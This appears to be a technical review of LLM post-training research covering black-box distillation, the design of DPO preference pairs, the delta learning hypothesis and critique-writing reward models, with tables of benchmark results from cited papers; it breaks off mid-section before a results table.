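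$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y|x)}{q(y|x)} + c(x)$$

where $\tau$ is the teacher's probability of writing the answer, $q$ is the student's, and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the student does the reverse. The score for A is then 2.8 points higher than for B. If the student came to match the teacher exactly, every answer to a prompt would get the same score and the training signal would disappear. GAD therefore has the same target as copying, whereas a judge can also reward answers that are better than the teacher's.

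A black-box teacher can provide real judgements. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes a method called OVD, in which the teacher repeatedly scores the student's own answers during training. The paper calls OVD effective but expensive, because the teacher has to keep running throughout.

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparisons in a much simpler way. The student answers every prompt once before any training. It then trains briefly on copying the teacher's answers, followed by DPO, which always treats the teacher's answer as preferred and the student's original answer as rejected. SODA needs no judge or discriminator because it assumes that a small student's answers are almost always worse than those of the teacher, GPT-5-Chat.

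The table gives average scores over four sets of prompts. GPT-4o rated the student's answer and its own reference answer from 1 to 10. The score is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings combined, so 50 means they are equal. If the reference answer gets 8, one point in the table is worth about 0.3 points on GPT-4o's scale.

| Student | Before training | Copying only | GAD | SODA |
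|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.4 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 49.6 | 49.5 | 51.3 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.9 | 47.5 | 48.7 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 51.3 |

Copying alone hardly changed the Qwen students' scores and raised the Llama students' scores by 1.3 to 1.5 points. GAD scored 1.0 to 1.8 points higher than copying, and SODA scored 1.8 to 2.6 points higher. With a weaker teacher, Qwen2.5 14B, GAD beat copying by an average of 0.2 points for the smaller Llama student and 1.1 points for the larger one.

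Both stages of GAD seem to matter. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 50.8 on the main test set with both stages, 49.7 when Ye and colleagues skipped the copying stage, and 49.2 with copying alone.

SODA took about 4 hours to train a 7-billion-parameter student on eight GPUs, while GAD took about 40. SODA also scored at least as well in 15 of 16 comparisons. However, Chen and colleagues used the published scores for GAD and copying instead of rerunning those methods. Small differences in set-up could account for some of SODA's lead, which averages only 0.9 points.

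### How much of the gain is real

The GPT-4o scores probably reflect style as well as ability. GPT-5-Chat itself averages 50.3, lower than three of the trained students, but an 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to answer questions better than GPT-5-Chat.

Longer answers are one possible reason for GAD's higher scores. On the main test set, its answers were 13 to 38% longer than those of students that had only copied. On two of the other sets, however, GAD's answers were at most 13% longer than the original students' and still scored 1.1 to 2.3 points higher. Human annotators also preferred GAD's answers to those of both the original students and the students that had only copied. In almost every comparison, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

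Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with two students and three other evaluators. GAD beat copying by an average of 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and the evaluator. Copying scored higher in 2 of the 24 individual comparisons, both with the Qwen student and the newest evaluator, Qwen3.5-27B.

They also trained GAD's discriminator partly on the student's earlier answers, so that it would still recognise mistakes the student had recently stopped making but might make again. This added another 1.0 to 2.0 points. The second stage therefore seems to help, but how much depends on the evaluator and on details of the method.

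In DPO, the second stage also shows the student more of the teacher's answers, and this extra exposure might explain the benefit. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding problems in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*. When they used gibberish as the rejected answers, DPO added little beyond further training on the preferred ones, so the benefit depends on what the student learns to reject.

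### Why the later results differ

SODA and GAD use GPT-5-Chat's answers for both the copying and the comparisons, so the gain from the second stage cannot come from introducing a stronger model late, as it probably did in the recipes that Sharma and colleagues criticised. Yet Sharma and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 as both teacher and judge closely resembles SODA. Each pair contained one answer from GPT-4 and one from the student. If GPT-4 nearly always preferred its own answer, its labels would have been almost the same as SODA's automatic labels.

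However, the two studies had different aims. Sharma and colleagues tested whether preference training could replace copying on 90% of the prompts, and found that it worked about as well, whereas Chen and colleagues tested whether it could improve on copying. Chen and colleagues' student models were also already trained to follow instructions, so they had less to learn from copying than the base models in Sharma and colleagues' study.

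The rejected answers may matter too. In the earlier study, they came from students that had already copied GPT-4, whereas SODA's came from the student before any training. When Chen and colleagues replaced SODA's rejected answers with new ones partway through DPO, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score fell from 49.2 to 48.5, or to 47.8 when they made the change later. They think the new answers were not as clearly worse than the teacher's, so the student had less to learn from each pair.

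Chen and colleagues expect the same problem with much larger students, of around 72 billion parameters, whose answers before training may sometimes be as good as the teacher's. Marking the teacher's answer as preferred would then be wrong for some pairs, and finding those pairs would require a judge.

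## How good the preferred and rejected answers need to be

A correctly labelled preference pair can still be poor training data. Its value depends on the quality of the preferred answer, the quality gap between the two answers, and how likely the student model is to generate each one. These properties are hard to study separately because replacing one answer usually changes at least two of them. Surprisingly, a student can improve even when both answers are worse than those it already generates.

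### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with an artificial goal: writing as many sections with bold headings as possible. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 such sections per answer before training. The team then trained copies of it on answers with fixed numbers of sections:

| Training | Bold sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
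| None | 5.9 |
| Copying answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| Copying answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Copying answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Training the student to copy three-section answers reduced its number of sections towards three. Training it to prefer three sections to two taught it to keep adding sections, until nearly every word was a heading. The last two rows rule out a general effect of DPO, since the number of sections rose sharply only when the preferred answer had more of them. The result is also a warning, because the pairs taught the student to add sections without showing it how many were enough.

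The delta learning hypothesis is that the difference between two answers (the delta) can be enough to improve a student, even if copying the better answer would make it worse. To test this on ordinary tasks, Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback answer from a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. DPO on the remaining pairs raised Llama 3.1 8B's average over eight benchmarks slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5, while copying the preferred answers cut it to 56.1. Training the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's also raised its average, to 64.3, while training it with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

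The gains were larger for a student that had been through SFT but no preference training. Geng and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model. Tülu 3's developers had GPT-4o score answers from much larger models. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took answers from two small models and always preferred the larger model's answer, without using a judge.

| Preference data for DPO | Average over 11 benchmarks |
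|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, labelled by GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |

The best student finished almost six points above Qwen 2.5 3B, the model whose answers it had learned to prefer. But Qwen 2.5 3B was weak only on average. It beat the untrained student on seven of the 11 benchmarks and scored 63.1 on MATH, against the student's 31.2, so some of the improvement may be ordinary learning from a better model. The pair of 1.5B and 0.5B models is a cleaner test, because the 1.5B model was clearly better than the student only on MATH. The student still improved from 76.0 to 79.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the 1.5B model scored 66.2.

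### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove that this can work in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and it outputs yes or no depending on whether a data point lies on the side it points toward. One direction is always right, and a model's error rate is its angle to that direction divided by 180°, so angles of 36°, 54° and 72° give accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%.

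Suppose a student with 80% accuracy learns to prefer the answers of a 70% model to those of a 60% model. Training moves it towards the 70% model's direction and away from the 60% model's. The 70% model points further along the true direction (cos 54° = 0.59, against cos 72° = 0.31), so the difference between them also points that way, by 0.28. The student improves if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle$$

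Here $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines for the student, the preferred model and the rejected model. Each $e$ is a model's error, the part of its direction perpendicular to the truth. The left side is the useful signal, about 0.10 in this example. The right side is large only if the errors in the difference line up with the student's own. With many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost always close to perpendicular, so the right side is near zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such model pairs would improve the student.

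The theorem guarantees an improvement, though it may be small. If the errors of all three models are unrelated, the best step in this example raises accuracy from 80% to only about 80.2%, and a step twice as large cancels the gain. If the two weak models err in the same direction but the student does not, the weak models' errors largely cancel and the best step raises accuracy to about 87%. Models from one family probably share many errors, which may be partly why pairing them works.

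### Where the gains level off

Geng and colleagues tested how large the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers must be by making 21 datasets, one for each pair of the seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. The student's results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Once the model writing the preferred answers was about as good as the student, using a stronger one added little. Training the student using DPO with preferred answers from the 3B model beat training it to copy the 72B model's answers, although this student had already copied strong answers during SFT.

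Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. During training, the student became less likely to write either answer. DPO allows this because its loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, so values of −1 and −4 give the same loss as +2 and −1. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most harm when both answers are much better than the student's, because the student then learns to avoid good answers.

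Training a student to prefer a larger model's answers over a smaller model's doesn't always help. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training on pairs from 7B and 3B versions of a search agent lowered an 8B student's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions. In the same paper, when only one answer in a pair was correct, it came from the larger model 84.5 to 89.1% of the time on agent tasks, but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks.

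### Does the preferred answer matter most?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, seem to conclude the opposite, that the quality of the preferred answer matters most. They started from the same SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt. The table shows their results with 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

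| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Changing the rejected answer moved the AlpacaEval score by at most 2.9 points, while changing the preferred one moved it by 10.7. A better preferred answer also widens the gap between the two answers, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate these effects. Better preferred answers added 7.1 or 8.7 points when the gap was held nearly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 or 1.4 when the preferred answers were identical.

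They also derive the student that minimises the DPO loss, assuming that the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the student learns exactly the distribution of the preferred answers. Pan and colleagues take this to suggest that the preferred answers limit what the student can achieve. But at the more usual $\beta = 0.1$, an answer twice as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones has its odds multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Under the formula, a student can therefore go well beyond its preferred answers, as the student with 81 bold sections did.

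They also prove that DPO cannot make a good answer more likely if that answer never appears in the data. This holds only if training on one answer doesn't change the probabilities of unseen answers. Language models don't meet that condition, because they generalise from one answer to another. In the heading experiment, for example, no training answer had close to 81 sections.

The two papers' experiments conflict less than their conclusions. In both papers, widening an already clear gap between preferred and rejected answers adds little. Training on Pan and colleagues' weakest pairs also doubled the AlpacaEval score, from 12.7 to 25.8, which fits the delta learning hypothesis. The papers do disagree about whether preferred answers well above the student's level keep helping.

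Part of that disagreement comes from what each group measured. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, while Pan and colleagues' largest effects are on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as the evaluator. Their reward model and that evaluator may give higher scores to the same style, in which case some of the "quality" is style. On GSM8K, the results vary by at most 2.2 points across pairs.

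A student can also score high on AlpacaEval without strong preferred answers. Geng and colleagues' student reached 36.1 after learning to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, which itself scores 17.8. That is close to the 36.5 achieved with Pan and colleagues' best pairs, though it took about six times as many prompts. Better preferred answers seem most worthwhile for open-ended chat when prompts are limited.

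### Whose mistakes to reject

Pan and colleagues' theory suggests that training against a student's own mistakes, as SODA does, may add little. When $\beta$ is small, DPO pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down with nearly equal force on every pair. If the rejected answers are fresh samples from the student, the downward pushes cancel on average, because lowering every answer in proportion to how often the student writes it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The training is then close to copying the preferred answers. In their experiment on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and further copying scored 35.8.

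Cai and colleagues tested other sources of rejected answers on coding problems. They first trained Qwen 2.5 students with 7 to 72 billion parameters to copy GPT-4o's solutions, then trained them with DPO on 24,248 new problems. GPT-4o's solutions were always the preferred answers, and only the source of the rejected ones changed. Unit tests marked the answers, so the results don't depend on a judge's mistakes or preferences. Every preferred solution passed, and every rejected one failed at least one test.

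Rejected answers from smaller models worked better than the student's own at every size. When Llama 3.2 1B gradually replaced the 14B student's original model as the source of rejected answers, the share of correct solutions rose from 59.73% to 63.28%, averaged over four attempts at each of 5,000 problems. The share of problems solved at least once in those attempts rose much less, from 72.4% to 73.2%, so the student mainly became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. For the 72B student, the smaller model's advantage over the original model disappeared when the student always wrote its most likely answer instead of sampling.

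Several controls help show where the gain comes from. In the table, "own" means the student's answers from before it copied GPT-4o. The last three columns use the best smaller model for each student.

| Student | More copying, no DPO | Own | Gibberish | Shuffled code | Code for another problem | Code for the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3% | 54.6% | 57.4% | 57.9% | 58.6% | 58.5% |
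| 14B | 60.9% | 59.6% | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.0% | 62.6% |
| 32B | 64.5% | 63.9% | 64.5% | 65.2% | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| 72B | 65.0% | 65.9% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 66.4% | 67.5% |

The three smaller students did worse when the rejected answers were their own wrong answers than when they were gibberish, or with no DPO at all. Only the 7B student gained much from rejecting gibberish of the same length. Rejecting failed code written for a different problem worked better than rejecting gibberish, even though that code could not teach the student about a specific mistake. With its tokens shuffled so that it was no longer a program, the code kept 40 to 93% of its advantage over gibberish. Each step in the table is small, but the order is nearly the same for all four students. Part of the benefit therefore comes from rejecting text that looks like code, and only part from the particular error.

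According to Cai and colleagues, the student's own answers worked poorly as rejected answers because they were close to correct. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number is plainly wrong, but one that returns either the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, fails only when every number is negative. Rejecting the second program also discourages the correct code it contains.

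To test this idea, the team sampled eight wrong answers per problem from each source and made two selections, one of answers the 14B student was more likely to write and one of answers it was less likely to write. They matched the selections on length and on the share of unit tests passed. With answers from a 1.5B model, rejecting the less likely ones gave 63.1% and rejecting the more likely ones gave 61.9%. Rejecting the less likely answers gave the higher result for all five sources. Using smaller models also cut the estimated compute needed to generate rejected answers by at least half.

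### When the source gives away the label

Always taking the preferred answer from one model and the rejected answer from another has a drawback: the student can learn to recognise the models instead of the quality of their work. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature of style predicts the label. If the preferred model shows the feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, guessing from that feature alone is right with probability

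$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the other in 30%, bullet points alone predict 70% of the labels. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't change that figure, and the same is true of any other consistent bias.

The team took a dataset of judged answers from many models and replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, always preferring the 4B model's. All six students improved on average when trained on the judged data. When trained on the replacement data, three got worse and the others gained much less or nothing. An OLMo 2 student with 1 billion parameters gained 4.8 points from the judged data but lost an average of 0.1 points across several such pairs of models. During training, students ranked the replacement pairs correctly much more often than the judged ones, but they improved less.

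Length was one clue to which answer was preferred, since the preferred answer was longer in 82% of the Qwen3 pairs, compared with 55% of the judged ones. Pairs from OLMo 2 models had almost no difference in length but still gave poor results. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only the answers' formatting could distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones fairly well, and perfectly for another pair of models.

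Using answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of four students, but not to the level of the judged data. Curci and colleagues therefore show that pairing a large model with a small one does not reliably replace a judge. Geng and colleagues' recipe also matched the judged data for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student. It is unclear why the pairing worked so well for them, because the two groups used different pairs of models as well as different students.

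The same shortcut may be more dangerous in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six students on 10,000 safety-related prompts, then gave them 100 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the students' answers the worst rating for harm.

| Student | GPT-4o's answer preferred to the student's | Best and worst answers from 11 models | Best and worst of the student's own answers |
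|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 30% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 66% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 39% | 29% |

A reward model chose the best and worst answers for the last two columns. When GPT-4o wrote every preferred answer, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of answer almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the students learned surface cues instead of caution. The researchers could not identify those cues. In a similar dataset with human-chosen answers, matching length, cleaning up the format and matching relevance to the prompt did not make the student meaningfully safer.

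The advantage of using only the student's own answers is less certain. On a cruder measure based on stock refusal phrases, the pool of 11 models did best or tied for best with every student. Pairing GPT-4o's answers with the student's did worse than that pool on both measures. On general benchmarks, the source of the pairs made almost no difference.

A dataset can still be useful when the source of its answers is recognisable. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o wrote every preferred answer, and DPO still helped when a smaller model wrote the rejected ones. Unit tests guaranteed a real difference between the answers in each pair, but assuming that GPT-4o's answer is always safer gives no such guarantee.

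### Pairs the student writes itself

If the student writes both answers in a pair, the preferred one can't be identified by which model wrote it. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared these on-policy pairs with pairs from UltraFeedback, whose answers were written by other models. A reward model labelled both kinds, and every student trained on the same number of pairs. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

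| Pairs for DPO | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| Other models' answers | 14.2% | 27.9% |
| The student's own answers | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| An equal mix | 20.6% | 29.4% |

Combining on-policy answers with other models' answers worked better than using either alone, and neither source was clearly better overall. For Llama, on-policy pairs gave win rates 5.7 points higher on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding, while other models' answers gave win rates about 3 points higher on creative writing and recommendations. Each category contains only a fraction of AlpacaEval's prompts, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

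The coding result seems to contradict Cai and colleagues, who found the student's own wrong answers harmful. But their preferred answers came from GPT-4o, so the student was never trained to prefer its own correct answers to its own wrong ones. Cai and colleagues also ran the code, while AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge which answer is better.

Variety alone doesn't explain why mixing helped. When Li and Khashabi sampled more randomly from the Llama student to get more varied answers, its win rate fell from 26.9% to 26.2%. Asking it for different answers lowered the win rate to 21.4%. Both methods made the answers worse as well as more varied. When the team kept only part of UltraFeedback, pairs with two good answers usually worked better than pairs with a large gap between the answers, which supports Pan and colleagues' emphasis on quality.

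A small share of on-policy answers may be enough. When Pan and colleagues mixed in rejected answers from the student for 10% of the data, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. With weaker preferred answers, it rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case.

### What students learn from reasoning pairs

In *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a student model improved at mathematics even when the preferred solutions were incorrect. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to 3,500 problems, and an 8-billion-parameter student trained on four kinds of pair. The student scored about 71.1% before training. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones, the natural choice for problems with a definite answer, gave the best result, 73.0%. Preferring one incorrect solution to another still gave 71.9%, and even preferring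 incorrect solutions to correct ones helped.

That last result is hard to interpret. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reverses DPO's first update, so if the gains came from correctness, one order should have helped and the other hurt, as in Geng and colleagues' reversed tests. Some of the improvement probably came from something other than correctness, and differences of about a point may partly be noise.

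Lee, Zhou and colleagues also used the same rejected solutions throughout, all from one 3-billion-parameter model, and took the preferred ones from increasingly capable models. The student's mathematics scores barely changed, but its science and coding results improved steadily. The team credits the wider gap between preferred and rejected solutions. However, the preferred solutions also improved as the gap widened, so Pan and colleagues' explanation would fit equally well.

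The quality gap between the two answers in a pair was useful for selecting data. A judge rated solutions on five qualities, including whether they used the facts of the problem, calculated accurately and avoided irrelevant material. Training on all 16,500 pairs achieved 60% on hard mathematics, and training on only the 5,000 with the largest gap in any one quality came within 0.65 points of that. The most consistently useful quality was step coherence, or whether each step follows from the one before.

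## What a written critique adds to a preference label

A preference label records which of two answers was preferred, which is at most one bit of information, while a critique can also record why. Critiques make reward models more accurate, and they can help train a student directly. But the best-known estimate, that one critique is worth 40 labelled pairs, comes from a comparison with an unusually weak reward model. Later experiments suggest that a critique replaces far fewer pairs.

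In the earlier example, the label doesn't show whether the Ramaphosa answer won because it was correct, because it was longer or because it mentioned its last update. Training a reward model on thousands of other pairs might eventually separate these explanations, but a single critique noting that Zuma left office in 2018 shows that the answer won because it was correct.

A critique is valuable partly because a strong critic may supply facts that the reward model lacks. The rest of its value comes from extra computation, which doesn't require a stronger critic. An ordinary reward model has to find and weigh an answer's faults in a single pass, whereas a model that writes a critique can work through them before it gives a score.

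### Scoring an answer together with its critique

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, started with 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers labelled by people. A critic read each answer separately and wrote a short paragraph on its helpfulness and correctness. The team appended each critique to its answer and trained a reward model to score the combined text, with the loss

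$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,\,y_w{:}c_w) - r_\phi(x,\,y_l{:}c_l) - m\big)\Big]$$

Here $c_w$ and $c_l$ are the critiques of the preferred and rejected answers, and the colon means that one text follows the other. Without the critiques and $m$, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. The margin $m$ is larger when the annotator thought the preferred answer was much better. If the scores differ by 1, a margin of 0.5 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.47, so training widens the score gap more when the preferred answer is clearly better. Such pairs were rare in this dataset, where annotators rated the preferred answer only slightly better in 86.6% of pairs.

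At test time, the same critic also comments on each answer, and the reward model scores the answer and comment together. The experiments used six critics, from LLaMA2-7B-Chat to GPT-4 Turbo, and three starting points for the reward model.

### Where the figure of 40 comes from

Ye and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter base model on up to 200,000 preference pairs without critiques. They then estimated how many pairs without critiques the model needed to match the RewardBench score it reached with 5,000 pairs with critiques. The accuracies below are simple averages of the benchmark's four categories.

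| Critic | Accuracy with 5,000 pairs | Plain pairs needed to match | Plain pairs per pair with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 5,000 | 1 |
| Command R | 59.2% | 62,000 | 12 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 59.2% | 62,000 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 61.4% | 90,000 | 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.0% | over 200,000 | over 40 |

The claim that a critique is worth 40 pairs comes from the last row. Every pair has two critiques, so the figure applies to a pair with both its critiques, not to a single critique.

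Estimates of how many plain pairs the critiques are equivalent to are also imprecise, because accuracy rises slowly with more plain pairs. Command R's critiques added 2.7 points, as much as 57,000 extra pairs would. Sampling error alone is about one point on each average, which at that rate is equivalent to about 21,000 pairs.

The gains stated in the paper's text are larger than those in its table of results. Weighting the categories by their number of test prompts brings the two closer, but it reproduces only one of the four stated gains:

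| Critic and starting model | Gain stated in the text | Simple average | Weighted by prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, 7B base | 16 points | 8.3 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 35B base | 14 points | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| Command R+, 7B base | 10 points | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| Command R+, 35B base | 6.2 points | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Both critics still help under any weighting, and GPT-4 Turbo helps more.

### Why the comparison favours critiques

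With 5,000 plain pairs, the 35B reward model was right on only 25% of chat prompts. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had probably learned a misleading cue. With more pairs, its accuracy on chat reached 91%. That change alone raises the simple average of the four categories by 16.5 points, more than GPT-4 Turbo's critiques did. A model trained on 200,000 plain pairs could therefore score lower than one trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques only if its accuracy fell in other categories. Ye and colleagues do report that accuracy on Chat Hard, a category of trick questions, fell as the data grew. The exchange rate therefore partly reflects the plain reward model's unusual results.

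The critic's help at test time is a bigger problem, because the experiment compares a reward model working alone with one assisted by GPT-4 Turbo. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same version of GPT-4 Turbo scores 86.0% on RewardBench when it chooses the better answer itself. The best reward model that read its critiques scored 70.4%. Seeing both answers together makes the choice easier, but anyone able to call GPT-4 Turbo on every answer would probably get better results by asking it to choose.

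Ye and colleagues argue that critiques do more than pass on the critic's knowledge, because reward models given Command R+'s critiques scored far higher on reasoning than Command R+ itself. But Command R+ scored only 6.7%, largely because it often gave both answers the same score and the test counted ties as mistakes. A clearer test would supply critiques during training and withhold them afterwards, to show what the reward model itself had learned.

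Critiques could also lower scores. LLaMA2-7B-Chat's critiques lowered the 7B base model's average from 49.7% to 47.0%. When the reward model started from Command R, which had already had preference training, it scored 69.5% without critiques. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised this to 70.4%, a difference within the noise, and the other five critics lowered it by about 4 to 8 points. Command R+ was the second-best critic for both base models but the worst for Command R. Even with the 35B base model, the advantage from Command R+'s critiques almost disappeared at 200,000 pairs.

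### Reward models that write their own critiques

Yu and colleagues rebuilt the method with a much stronger reward model, based on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and compared it with reward models that write their own critiques. All four models in the table learned from the same preference pairs.

| Source of critiques | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 74.5% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 86.2% |
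| Another model, as in Ye and colleagues' method | 97.6% | 76.8% | 88.5% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| Itself, after learning from a teacher (CLoud) | 98.0% | 75.6% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 87.6% |
| Itself, without a teacher (Critic-RM) | 97.5% | 79.6% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 90.5% |

The paper reports an average of 86.4% for the plain model, slightly above the mean of its four category scores. By either figure, supplying critiques from another model added only about one point once the plain reward model was competent, so the forty-fold saving doesn't apply to strong reward models.

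*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLoud, a reward model that first learns to copy critiques by Llama 3.1 405B. It then writes its own critiques of the training answers and learns to score each answer using both the answer and its own critique. In the paper's experiments, this raised RewardBench accuracy by 4.65 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 points for a 70-billion-parameter one.

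The improvement was smaller when the reward models chose the best of 16 answers. Critiques raised the win rate of the chosen answers by 1.84 points with the 8B reward model and 0.89 with the 70B one. Training the scoring step on the teacher's critiques instead of the model's own lowered the win rate by 3.31 and 1.56 points, so both models did worse than with no critiques. The teacher's critiques were presumably better, but the scorer was given only the model's own at test time, so it had learned to rely on better critiques than it received.

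Critic-RM, Yu and colleagues' own method, needs no teacher model. The model writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. If the average scores contradict the human label, the method drops the pair. The model then ranks its critiques of the remaining answers and keeps the best two for training. About 60% of the resulting gain in the table comes from safety prompts.

Part of the gain may come from cleaner labels, because pairs on which a strong model disagrees with the annotator are more likely to be mislabeled. Without the filter, the method performed poorly.

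Critic-RM trained on 10% of the labels was more accurate than the plain reward model trained on all of them. This is the best later support for the idea that critiques reduce the need for labels. However, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 84.0% as a judge with no preference training on these pairs, about two points below the plain reward model trained on the full set. Writing critiques let the reward model use abilities it already had, so it had less to learn from the labels.

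The starting model matters for this approach too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that training a critique-writing reward model failed when it started from an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B Instruct but worked when it started from a related reasoning model. *RM-R1* trains reasoning reward models that write their own criteria for chat prompts, or solutions to math and coding problems, before judging the answers.

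### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Most reward models that write critiques now learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward for choosing the answer that people preferred. The weakness of this reward is that a model can earn it half the time by guessing. If a model finds a sound reason for its choice on half the pairs and guesses on the rest, it will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct choices will have no sound reason behind them.

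*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared models' critiques with human critiques of the same answers, and counted a model's critique as flawed if it missed the main points of the human one. By this measure, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, though some of these critiques may have made a different but valid point. Such mismatches were very rare in mathematics, where a wrong method rarely leads to the right answer.

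Human critiques made the models' critiques much easier to check. On 49 hand-labelled examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73% of the time by itself and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. GPT-4o mini improved from 27% to 73%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used human critiques to reward sound reasons as well as correct verdicts. Of their 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 came with human critiques. Qwen3.7-Max, a large commercial model, turned these into lists of key points that a good critique should make. A helper model learned to write similar lists for the other 48,000 pairs, and another helper checked the reward model's critiques against them. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and $1 + \lambda q$ for a correct one, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the critique's quality and

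$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Here $m$ is the number of key points the critique gets right, $u$ the number it leaves out and $e$ the number it gets wrong. A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. A mistake lowers the score more than an omission does. The helpers are needed only during training.

Unlike Ye and colleagues, the team also trained students with the resulting reward models. The student was a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, and the reward models were based on Gemma 3 12B:

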